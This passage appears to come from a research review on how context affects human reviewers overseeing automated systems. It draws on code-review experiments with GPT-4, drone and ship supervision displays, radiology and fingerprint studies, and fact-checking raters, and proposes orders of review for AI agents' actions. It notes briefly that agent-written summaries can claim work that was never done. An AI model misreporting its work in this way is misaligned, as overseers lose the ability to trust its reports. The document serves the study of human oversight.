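A reviewer can also receive a list of suspected problems before she reads the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested this with 29 developers and small Java and Python programs containing planted problems. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some starting from a review that was presented as automated but in which the researchers had listed every planted problem.

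| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | All problems reported (average) | Different lines commented on, across 24 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| Review listing every planted problem | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers working alone found half of all the problems. If developers given GPT-4's reviews had found half of the problems it missed, they would have reached about 71%, but they added very little. The problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder, but the developers also commented on fewer parts of the code. Their attention seems to have narrowed to the places the automated review had flagged.

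The longer reviews therefore looked more thorough than they were. Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported about four more problems per program, but most of these were minor. The developers did not find more of the serious ones, save time or feel more confident. The study was small, and by a rough calculation from its statistical model, the automated review could have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted problem.

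A current model would probably list more than 42% of the problems, and the third condition suggests that developers would keep most of the correct comments. The number of defects found would then rise even if the developers found none themselves. It is more worrying that people rarely found the defects the automated review had missed, because those are the ones that need a human reviewer. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. The paper suggests holding back the automated review until the person has reviewed the code, but developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared AI reviews shown up front with AI help on demand at the car-software company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred to have the AI go first.

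More recent experiments with planted bugs have varied labels instead of comments. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned statements about the author's job title and use of AI. The job title biased the ratings even though it carried no information about the code, while the AI label did not bias them. Facts about an author may be useful in real life, where senior developers probably write better code on average, but a reviewer can't use them to identify which line is wrong.

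### Faster merging and better review

Most large studies of code review can't measure missed defects, because nobody knows how many defects there were. They use outcomes such as merge rates, delays and comments instead. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from 2019 or earlier, before coding agents. Developers surveyed for the paper valued descriptions that explained the purpose of a change and the code itself. But the element that best predicted merging and active discussion was a statement of what kind of feedback the pull request's author wanted.

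This is useful advice for an author who wants her work merged, but a higher merge rate, like a higher approval rate, is not evidence of better review. Delays are just as ambiguous. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that pull requests took longer to close after a company introduced an AI reviewer, possibly because authors were fixing the problems it had pointed out, which would be a good sign. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on code written by people, which could reflect either closer scrutiny or worse code.

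Meta's evidence for ARCTIC has the same weakness. Maddila and colleagues report that developers approved 90.2% of the system's statements of intent and that showing drift scores reduced misalignment by a further 5.76 points. They also report that Meta had attributed no defects to changes that developers made and then reviewed themselves with the system. These results are promising, but some defects may have gone undetected or unattributed, especially those that give no outward sign. ARCTIC also ranks the parts of a change that most deserve attention, which could save a reviewer a lot of time or narrow her attention, as GPT-4's comments seem to have done. Meta could test for this narrowing by planting defects outside the highlighted parts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

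## Supervising drones and ships with the machine's plan or history on display

Few studies of code review vary only what the reviewer knows. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run this kind of experiment for over twenty years, mostly with simulated aircraft, drones and ships. They decide in advance which of the machine's plans are bad or which events matter, give people different displays, and count the mistakes they make. Some displays explain what the machine intends, while others list what happened while the supervisor was away.

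### Three levels of information about the machine

Much of the work on intentions uses the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Bhaskara's 2017 review for Australia's defence research agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, traces the model to Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which divides awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a fighter pilot perceives three enemy aircraft flying close together, understands what that implies about their aim, and projects whether they will attack.

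Chen and colleagues divided the information a supervisor gets about the machine into the same three levels. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the reasons for the proposal, including constraints and trade-offs. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is. In experiments, the fuller displays normally include everything on the barer ones.

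For example, one display in Bhaskara's review was for a search with two unmanned vehicles, Hawk and Panther. It listed Hawk's being the fastest aircraft among its reasons and showed a projection that Hawk would arrive first. The uncertainty it showed was that nobody knew how long the search would take, and that the agent "assumes that the man will be found quickly". People had to write assumptions like this last one by hand for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' list.

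Chen and colleagues did not claim that every supervisor needs all three levels. A supervisor in a hurry might need only the proposed action and expected outcome, though Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this.

### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the transparency levels on people directing several unmanned vehicles in a simulation ("UxV" covers air, land and sea vehicles). Operators first watched the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant. They then received a mission, and a planning agent recommended Plan A, with Plan B as its second choice. Plan A was sometimes wrong, and the operator had to decide whether to accept it or take Plan B.

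Every operator used all three displays. The simplest showed only the plan. The second added the factors behind the recommendation, such as speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The most detailed also showed what was uncertain, by making parts of the chart transparent and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Bhaskara reports the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and the improvement over the barest one. The other figures in the table are calculated from these, using the definitions given at the start, where a "hit" means rejecting a bad plan.

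| What the display showed | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 55% | 24% | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Plan and reasons | 67% | 13% | 1.57 | 0.34 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 81% | 11% | 2.10 | 0.17 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that context can make people more discerning. Sensitivity more than doubled, while the threshold for rejecting a plan changed only slightly. Operators did not reject more good plans, as they would have if the notes about uncertainty had just made them suspicious.

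Response time and reported workload did not differ between the displays. This is nearly the opposite of the Magentic-UI and HANSEL results, where speed and confidence improved more than accuracy. Operators with the most detailed display also trusted the agent's recommendations more than operators with the least detailed display did, even though they rejected more of the bad recommendations.

The operator always had a second plan to compare with the first, which probably helped. In the standard signal detection model, comparing two options gives a d′ about 1.4 times as high as judging one alone. This would inflate all three values but cannot explain the differences between them. A user who reviews a finished web search or a block of code usually has no alternative to compare it with.

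The supporting information was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so an operator could trust the facts on the display and use them to find faults in the plan. A language model that has misread a request will probably repeat the misreading when it explains its plan, and the reviewer then can't use the explanation to catch the error.

Even the simplest display showed operators the agent's plan. The experiment therefore measures how much it helped operators to also see reasons and uncertainty, but not how much the plan itself helped.

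### When more information did not help

Bhaskara reviews another experiment, by Wright and colleagues, in which people guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. The most basic message contained only the recommendation. A second version added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third also included the age of the report, such as one hour.

People accepted fewer bad suggestions when they were given the reason, but the benefit disappeared when they were also told the age of the report. Wright and colleagues observed that the time seemed to create ambiguity. This is more convincing than Bhaskara's suggestion that too much information can make people complacent, since a single time adds little information. A supervisor who knew that a fog report was an hour old would also need to know how quickly fog clears there. The notes in the Mercado study are easier to act on because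 they named the factor in doubt and what it might affect.

Predictions had a similarly uneven effect when people chose among three routes for a team of soldiers. In one experiment, extra information did not change the resources the team used. In a second, which added a robot, people used less fuel when they had the reasons behind the routes, but fuel use rose again when a chart also showed the predicted consequences. Battery use did not change. People with more information also spent longer at each checkpoint, so although extra information did not slow people down in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, that may not be a general rule.

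### Measuring situation awareness

Many of these studies measure situation awareness as well as decisions. Researchers often stop the simulation without warning and ask participants what is going on. Selkowitz and colleagues, also in Bhaskara's review, did this with people monitoring a robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. The questions followed Endsley's three parts of situation awareness: the robot's status, the reasons for its actions, and what it predicted would happen.

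The choice of display made no difference to answers about status. On the other two kinds of question, people scored highest when they could see both the robot's reasons and its predictions. Scores were lower when the display also showed uncertainty, but not significantly. Bhaskara takes the drop as a sign that people had too much information, but it is weak evidence of that.

A high score on such questions does not necessarily mean better oversight. If the screen shows why the robot turned left, a person who reads it can explain the turn even if it was a mistake. The questions would measure review quality better if the correct answers to some of them contradicted the robot's account.

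In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), people supervised a robot in simulated city streets with one of three amounts of information. The added information helped them calibrate their trust in the robot without excess workload, but it did not improve their situation awareness.

Recent work on ships is more favourable. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, combines such research with a systematic review of earlier experiments. It reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and concludes that insight into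 a system's reasoning is an important condition for safe supervision. The navigators knew the job, unlike many volunteers in laboratory studies, but interpreting a system's display is a different task from noticing that the system is about to make a mistake.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, used an assistant that assigned unmanned vehicles and a system that held a vessel in position. With more transparency, people had better situation awareness, performed better and reported a lower workload. The workload result is stronger than Mercado and colleagues' finding of no change. It seems that showing a machine's reasons often helps and need not add to people's workload, but that each further kind of information needs its own test.

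### A list of changes compared with a replay

A supervisor who has looked away can work out what she missed from the current state of the screen, watch a recording, or read a list of events prepared for her. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared all three, so it is one of the most direct tests of giving supervisors the history against leaving them to reconstruct it.

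Their 35 participants watched a map of about 50 aircraft around a warship and reported significant changes. In about half of these changes, an aircraft crossed inwards over a ring drawn 75, 50 or 25 miles from the ship. The rest included new aircraft, sudden drops in altitude and turns towards the ship. Participants reported a change by selecting the aircraft and then the attribute that had changed, such as range or speed.

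Each participant completed three 15-minute scenarios, with an average of 36 significant changes in each. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for either 30 seconds or two minutes each time, while the aircraft kept moving. One or two changes occurred during each short interruption and five or six during each long one.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five displays, an average of seven people per display. One group had only the map and data about the selected aircraft. A second could also replay events from the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed. A third had the same replay, with red triangles marking aircraft as they changed. A fourth had the triangles on the live map but no replay. The fifth had a table called CHEX, short for "Change History Explicit", which listed each change with its time, the aircraft and a short description. Selecting a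 row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

Some of the figures below come from *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John), which describes the same experiment.

| Display | Significant changes reported | Average time to report a change made during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 60% | 23 seconds |
| Map and replay | 60% | 32 seconds |
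| Map and marked replay | nearly 80% | – |
| Map and table of changes | 100% | 10 seconds |

The times count only the period when the participant could see the screen. People using the table also made the fewest false reports of changes, so they did not catch more simply by reporting more freely. With only seven people per display, the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, but a gap between 60% and 100% is hard to attribute to chance.

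The replay contained everything the participants needed and showed a two-minute interruption in only six seconds, but it did not help them notice more changes. St. John and colleagues describe it as worse than no aid. It was worse for speed, but participants reported the same share of changes with or without it. The researchers attribute the result to change blindness, people's tendency to miss even large changes when something interrupts their view or their attention is elsewhere. Participants had the same difficulty watching 50 aircraft in fast motion as watching them live, and they fell further behind during the replay.

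Participants did not seem to realise this. They played the basic replay more than 30 times per scenario and did not use it less as they gained experience. A full recording probably feels trustworthy because nothing is missing from it. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues seem to have felt much the same about the full Magentic-UI trace.

The triangles on the live map gave an incomplete history, marking which aircraft had changed but not how. Participants who saw them missed few changes but made more errors than any other group, because they often had to guess what the change was. An AI monitor that flags a session without identifying the doubtful decision could also leave a reviewer guessing.

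### Was the table too good?

The table listed exactly the changes that participants had to report, so a participant could go down the rows, select the matching attribute each time, and score 100% without understanding the situation. The experiment is good evidence that people find events much better with an accurate list than with a recording. It is weaker evidence of what they would do with those events, and a real officer also has to decide which aircraft is a threat.

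An earlier experiment by the same researchers came somewhat closer to that decision. Undergraduates had to identify the most threatening changes, both while watching the map and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With the map alone, they identified only 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence had been too high, and it fell by 26% after the task. Participants who used the table became more confident after the task, and their results justified the increase.

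This experiment also compared ways of presenting the same changes. A plain text table helped, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not help further. CHEX worked better because users could sort the changes and jump from a row to the aircraft on the map. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that people took 29% longer to find critical changes with the circles than with CHEX.

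St. John and Smallman recommend that software detect changes automatically, announce them without interrupting other work, show the user which matter most, and hide the details until she asks for them. They found an exception to the last rule. People supervising a mission did better when new messages from team members appeared on the map immediately and only old ones were hidden. Catching up is the main task for someone returning from an interruption, so clutter hinders her less than a delay does.

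The researchers designed CHEX themselves, but other groups have also found that a supplied history can help. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) tested an interactive timeline of past events for people supervising a team that controlled drones. Supervisors recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with the timeline, which sat on a separate display beside the main ones. Their task involved more than reporting changes, so this result makes it less likely that supplied histories help only when users can copy answers from them.

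### Why an agent's own summary may do worse

Supervisors in these experiments usually had few options. Operators in Mercado and colleagues' study chose between two plans, and the people routing soldiers chose among three paths. Someone reviewing a coding agent's plan may have to think of alternatives herself, including ones the agent never considered. A summary could list a rejected alternative, but the agent would choose which one.

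Training is a less convincing explanation. Van de Merwe and colleagues studied navigators, but St. John and colleagues recruited members of the public and gave them three five-minute guided practice scenarios. These recruits could become competent that quickly because the rules were few and didn't change. An organisation can also train the people who review its AI agents, but what counts as a mistake will change with every request.

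The naval researchers could also specify in advance which events mattered. Smallman and St. John's example is a rule that alerts the user when an aircraft drops below 10,000 feet. Similar rules would work for some AI agent actions, such as deleting a file, contacting a new web address or spending money. No such rule would have caught the billing code that ignored refunds, because nothing unusual happened when it ran. St. John and Smallman acknowledge that deciding which changes are significant is hard even in their field.

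The most important difference is the source of the information. The table of changes was correct because it drew on the simulation's data on every aircraft's position. An AI agent writes its own summary, and the pull-request descriptions discussed earlier show that such summaries can include work that was never done. The table in the naval experiment left out no changes, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice an omission. They would have had little reason to search the map for one, much like the developers who started from GPT-4's incomplete review.

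Software can avoid part of this problem by building the history from its own records of files, commands and payments instead of asking the agent what it did. Wu and colleagues' reports of a command's observed effects are close to this. Software can't do the same for the agent's reasons or uncertainty, because no log records them independently. The gains in Mercado and colleagues' experiment depended on that kind of information being right.

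## Radiologists and fingerprint examiners who see background information first

In the drone and ship experiments, supervisors could use the extra information while they were deciding. Doctors and forensic scientists disagree about whether reviewers should have it that early. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a persistent cough may read the X-ray better, or she may see what the cough has led her to expect. If she records a first impression before she learns about the cough, she might still benefit from knowing about it and be less biased by it.

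### Reading a scan with the patient's history

The main case for supplying context comes from a systematic review by Loy and Irwig (2004), *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*. They collected studies that compared how accurately people read medical tests with and without information about the patient. Readers were generally somewhat more accurate with the information, and Loy and Irwig concluded that the usual practice of supplying it seemed justified. However, Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* reports that some studies found that patient history helped radiologists, while others found that it biased them and led to more false positives.

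Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues later warned, in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, that this kind of comparison can make prior information seem to improve accuracy when the opposite is true. They propose judging the reading and the prior information together, which makes sense because the doctor who ordered the scan usually knows the history and will combine it with the radiologist's report.

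Suppose one in five patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. A shadow on the scan multiplies the odds by four, and a cough independently multiplies them by three. A radiologist who sees the shadow but doesn't know about the cough reports even odds. The treating doctor then factors in the cough and correctly arrives at 3 to 1, or 75%. A radiologist who knows about the cough reports 3 to 1 herself. If the doctor then factors in the cough again, he arrives at 9 to 1, or 90%. The second radiologist's report was more accurate, but it led the doctor to a worse estimate because he counted the cough twice.

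Similarly, a manager who relies on both an agent's summary and a reviewer's approval has less evidence than he thinks if the reviewer based her approval on that summary.

### Clinical history and AI predictions, tested separately

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested two kinds of context on 227 professional radiologists, who diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. Besides the X-ray, they might see the patient's clinical history, an AI model's predictions, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone.

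Each radiologist worked under all four conditions, so differences in skill between groups could not explain the results. Most (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under every condition, in four sessions at least two weeks apart to let their memories fade. The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. For each medical condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

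Clinical history reduced the average gap between a radiologist's probability estimate and the experts' verdict by 4.0%. The reduction was statistically significant but small, at roughly 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the gap averaged 0.22. The experts had also read the history, so a misleading note that swayed them and the radiologists in the same way would have counted as an improvement. The result held under several other definitions of the right answer, but those also relied on radiologists' opinions.

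Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. When they saw the predictions, the radiologists gave probabilities that were 18.3% closer to the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but less accurate when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

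Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. The model that fitted best was:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. An ideal radiologist would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

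The first mistake alone would only have made the AI less useful, because a radiologist who reacts too weakly still adjusts her estimate in the right direction. The second can lead her to adjust it in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a doubtful shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of a condition that affects 10% of patients at 50%. The AI, given the same X-ray, puts it at 40%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction implies odds six times higher than the base rate does. With the weights above, the radiologist would raise her estimate from 50% to 61%. But the AI had no information that she lacked, and its estimate was lower than hers, so she has little reason to raise her estimate and perhaps some reason to lower it.

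The radiologists did make this mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probability estimates on average, while an ideal reader would have lowered them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, also finds automation neglect.

These results suggest that context is easiest to use when it comes from outside the evidence the reviewer already has. An X-ray doesn't show a cough, and an agent's command may not show why the user wanted old files removed. But an agent's summary describes a run that the reviewer can already see in the trace. If the summary and the trace both look reasonable, she may feel that she has two reasons to approve, even though the summary adds little to the trace.

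An ideal reader who combined the AI's predictions with her own judgement would have beaten either alone. The radiologists could not do this, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The AI was an academic model published in 2019, so the figures may not hold for current products, but a better model would not stop people from treating its predictions as independent of their own judgement.

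### When the AI's reading is wrong

The radiologists in that experiment gave the AI too little weight, but radiologists can also give it far too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results.

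| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The difference between the two columns includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so it overstates that harm compared with giving no suggestion. The experiment also encouraged trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, then made 30% of the rest wrong.

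A more recent study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each level had about three readers, so one expert who was unusually willing to disagree with the AI could have made a large difference.

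Experience seems to help, but not reliably enough for an organisation to depend on it. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more.

Differences in how the AI's output was presented may help explain why some radiologists under-used the AI and others followed its wrong answers. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, participants saw probabilities and had studied 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, participants saw a rating on the same scale they had to use, so they could copy it.

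In hospitals, reliance also appears to grow over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at the start, but 12% by the second year. The cause is unclear, as with any rising approval rate.

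Patient mortality did not change, although each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans per month. This is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic mistakes. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, so unless their patients were very different, some of them must have been wrong.

### The AI's reading before or after one's own

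None of these studies isolates the effect of order, but *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) does. In that study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise their answers. Both groups saw the AI's confidence score for each finding, with a red triangle if the score was at least 60%.

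| | AI shown first | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's score first reported a finding 48% of the time when the score was just above the threshold for a red triangle, and 20% of the time when it was just below. Although the scores were almost the same, part of this jump of 28 percentage points may come from the findings themselves, since the rate also rose by 15 points among radiologists who had diagnosed first. Subtracting those 15 points suggests that seeing the triangle early added about 13 points.

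Radiologists who diagnosed first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of the answers the AI disagreed with. Committing to an answer protected them from bad advice, largely because it made them ignore the AI's advice even when it was good.

Whether it is better to see the AI's advice first depends on how often the advice is right. On the clear-cut findings, seeing it first raised accuracy by two points when the advice was right and lowered accuracy by four when it was wrong. These differences are uncertain, but if they are accurate and all errors are equally serious, the advice should come first when it is right more than two-thirds of the time. In this study, it was right 94% of the time.

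Seeing the AI's output first also had little effect on whether radiologists reported the most important findings, those that needed immediate care. They reported 67% of the ones the AI had flagged when they saw its output first and 65% when they saw it second. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

Seeing the AI's output first had another benefit. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw its output first wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the other group. They seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to check. The study was small. The radiologists also had no patient histories, so the study can't show whether history should also come second.

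### Fingerprints and the Madrid bombing

In 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings investigation to an innocent man. Several other experts confirmed the match, and it led to his arrest. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used this mistake to test how background information affects fingerprint examiners.

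They found five examiners who had each declared a pair of prints a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague gave each examiner the same pair again but said it was the FBI's mistaken match from Madrid. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months, but they didn't know this was the test. They were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One still called the pair a match, three now called it a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton, who ran a police fingerprint laboratory, had been certain nobody would change their mind.

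Critics objected that five examiners were too few and the story too unusual. Five are indeed too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, since four out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%. Dror and colleagues replied that even one susceptible examiner in five would have serious implications for criminal justice.

A bigger weakness is that nobody re-examined old prints without the Madrid story. Examiners sometimes miss true matches anyway. In a later test of 169 examiners, 85% wrongly excluded at least one matching pair, while only five examiners declared a false match. The story pushed examiners towards wrong exclusions, the more common error, so some might have changed their verdict without it. Even so, it would be surprising if, without the story, three of five had reversed a match they once considered clear.

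A follow-up experiment used more ordinary background information, such as a suspect's confession. Six examiners made 48 judgements in total and changed six earlier decisions, mostly on difficult prints. Ordinary context therefore seems to have a much weaker effect than the Madrid story, and to matter most when the evidence is unclear.

It was reasonable for the examiners to consider the story, since if it had been true, it would have been excellent evidence that the prints did not match. But a court needs the examiner's judgment of the prints alone, because it will hear the other evidence separately. If a confession influences that judgment, the court ends up counting the confession twice, as the doctor did with the cough.

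This suggests the right order depends on the reviewer's role. A developer who approves her own agent's command makes the final decision and needs all the relevant information. An auditor whose job is to catch what the developer missed is more useful if she reaches her verdict independently.

### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have proposed a procedure that gives examiners the information they need but controls when they see it. An early version for DNA evidence, *Sequential Unmasking*, dates from 2008. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) extended it into linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox*.

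In the "linear" procedure for comparing fingerprints, the examiner starts with only the print from the crime scene. She marks the features she can see, records them and notes how confident she is in each. She receives the suspect's print only after that, and then compares the two. The procedure is called linear because she works from the evidence to the suspect. If she saw the suspect's print first, she might think she saw its features in a smudge on the crime scene print.

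The second print may also reveal something she missed, so she can still revise her first analysis. The earlier version allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror, Thompson and colleagues thought this too permissive, because a record makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest letting an examiner revise fairly easily if she was unsure at first. If she was confident, the laboratory might forbid the change or have a second examiner review it blind. Other options are to limit the number of changes, or to let examiners add features but not delete them.

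The proposal appeared in a letter to a journal, with no trial of the procedure and no estimate of how long it takes. The veterinary study also raises the concern that people rarely change an answer once they have committed to it. If so, restricting changes may address a smaller problem than people's failure to revise, at least when the later information is good advice.

### Facts that bear on the decision and hints about the answer

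Dror, Thompson and colleagues would keep irrelevant information from the examiner altogether. A confession, for example, may help to establish guilt, but it has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. The procedure is meant for information that the examiner needs but that may bias her, such as the suspect's print.

For an AI agent, the same distinction might work out as follows.

| Information | Why it matters | When to show it |
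|---|---|---|
| The user's request and limits | They define what counts as acceptable | At the start |
| A record of what the action would change | It is the evidence | At the start |
| The agent's reasons and assumptions | They may reveal a relevant fact, but they also argue for approval | After a first verdict |
| Another system's verdict that the action is safe | It suggests the answer | After a first verdict |
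| The fact that colleagues approved similar requests today | It creates an expectation | Not at all |

The hardest decision is when to show the agent's assumptions. A statement such as "assumes the family lives outside Washington" exposes an error that the reviewer might otherwise miss, which is a reason to show it at the start. But if the agent adds that the assumption is reasonable, the statement becomes more like a hint.

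### A deletion request reviewed in this order

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to free up space on a company server and tells it to keep any file from the last 90 days that has no backup. The agent asks to delete a folder of 1,200 files.

The reviewer first sees the user's request, the command and a list of the files it would delete, which ordinary software has compiled. She notices that 40 files are less than 90 days old. She records a refusal, rates her confidence as moderate because she doesn't know whether the files have backups, and gives her reason. Then she reads the agent's explanation, which is that everything in the folder has a copy in the archive. She searches the archive for the 40 recent files and finds none of them. She keeps her verdict, which was logged before she read the explanation.

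If she had read the explanation first, she might have opened the archive, seen hundreds of matching file names and approved the request. She knew what to look for because she had already noticed the 40 files. If the copies had been there, she could have changed her verdict and logged the reason. If she had been highly confident in her refusal, a second reviewer who didn't know her verdict would have checked the archive before the change took effect.

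Suppose that reviewing everything at once takes 45 seconds per request. Recording a first verdict and logging the outcome adds 15 seconds, and one request in 20 needs a minute from a second reviewer, adding an average of three seconds. For 200 requests a day, the total rises from two and a half hours to three and a half. If the company uses the procedure only for the 20 irreversible requests, it adds six minutes.

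The actual added time could be lower or higher. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether they saw the AI's output before or after making their own diagnosis, but those who diagnosed first often spent little time on the output. A reviewer who properly checks an agent's explanation will need longer, and the agent may have to wait for her.

Forming a first verdict without the agent's account also takes more work when there is more material to review. A reviewer can judge one deletion fairly quickly this way. For a finished run with a log of thousands of words, she has to read much of the log, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

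## Explanations and critiques written by an AI for a human judge

Under the order of review suggested for the deletion request, the reviewer records a first verdict before seeing the agent's reasons, because they might persuade as well as inform her. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler precaution at Google DeepMind. They showed people an AI's evidence without its reasons or verdict.

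Their raters read single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and judged whether each was accurate. A separate AI assistant had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this material or none of it. The analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them, so raters could not do well by simply copying it.

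| What raters saw | Raters correct when the assistant was right | Raters correct when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
| Two full accounts arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

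Only the quotations helped raters when the assistant was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. With quotations, raters were correct 73.3% of the time overall. The paper gives 69.3% for raters without assistance, although its separate figures for right and wrong verdicts imply about 67%. Adding the reasoning and verdict made raters agree with the assistant more often, whether it was right or wrong.

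After the raters had practised, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations then no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences, and the full account with a confidence score made raters significantly less accurate than they were without help.

Dividing the work between the assistant and the raters was more reliable. The assistant's verdicts alone were 87.7% accurate across the full set. Using the raters' majority verdict wherever the assistant was unsure raised this to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters had quotations. But many of the raters with quotations had probably practised in earlier rounds, and practised raters without any help reached 90.3%, so the quotations may have added only about one percentage point.

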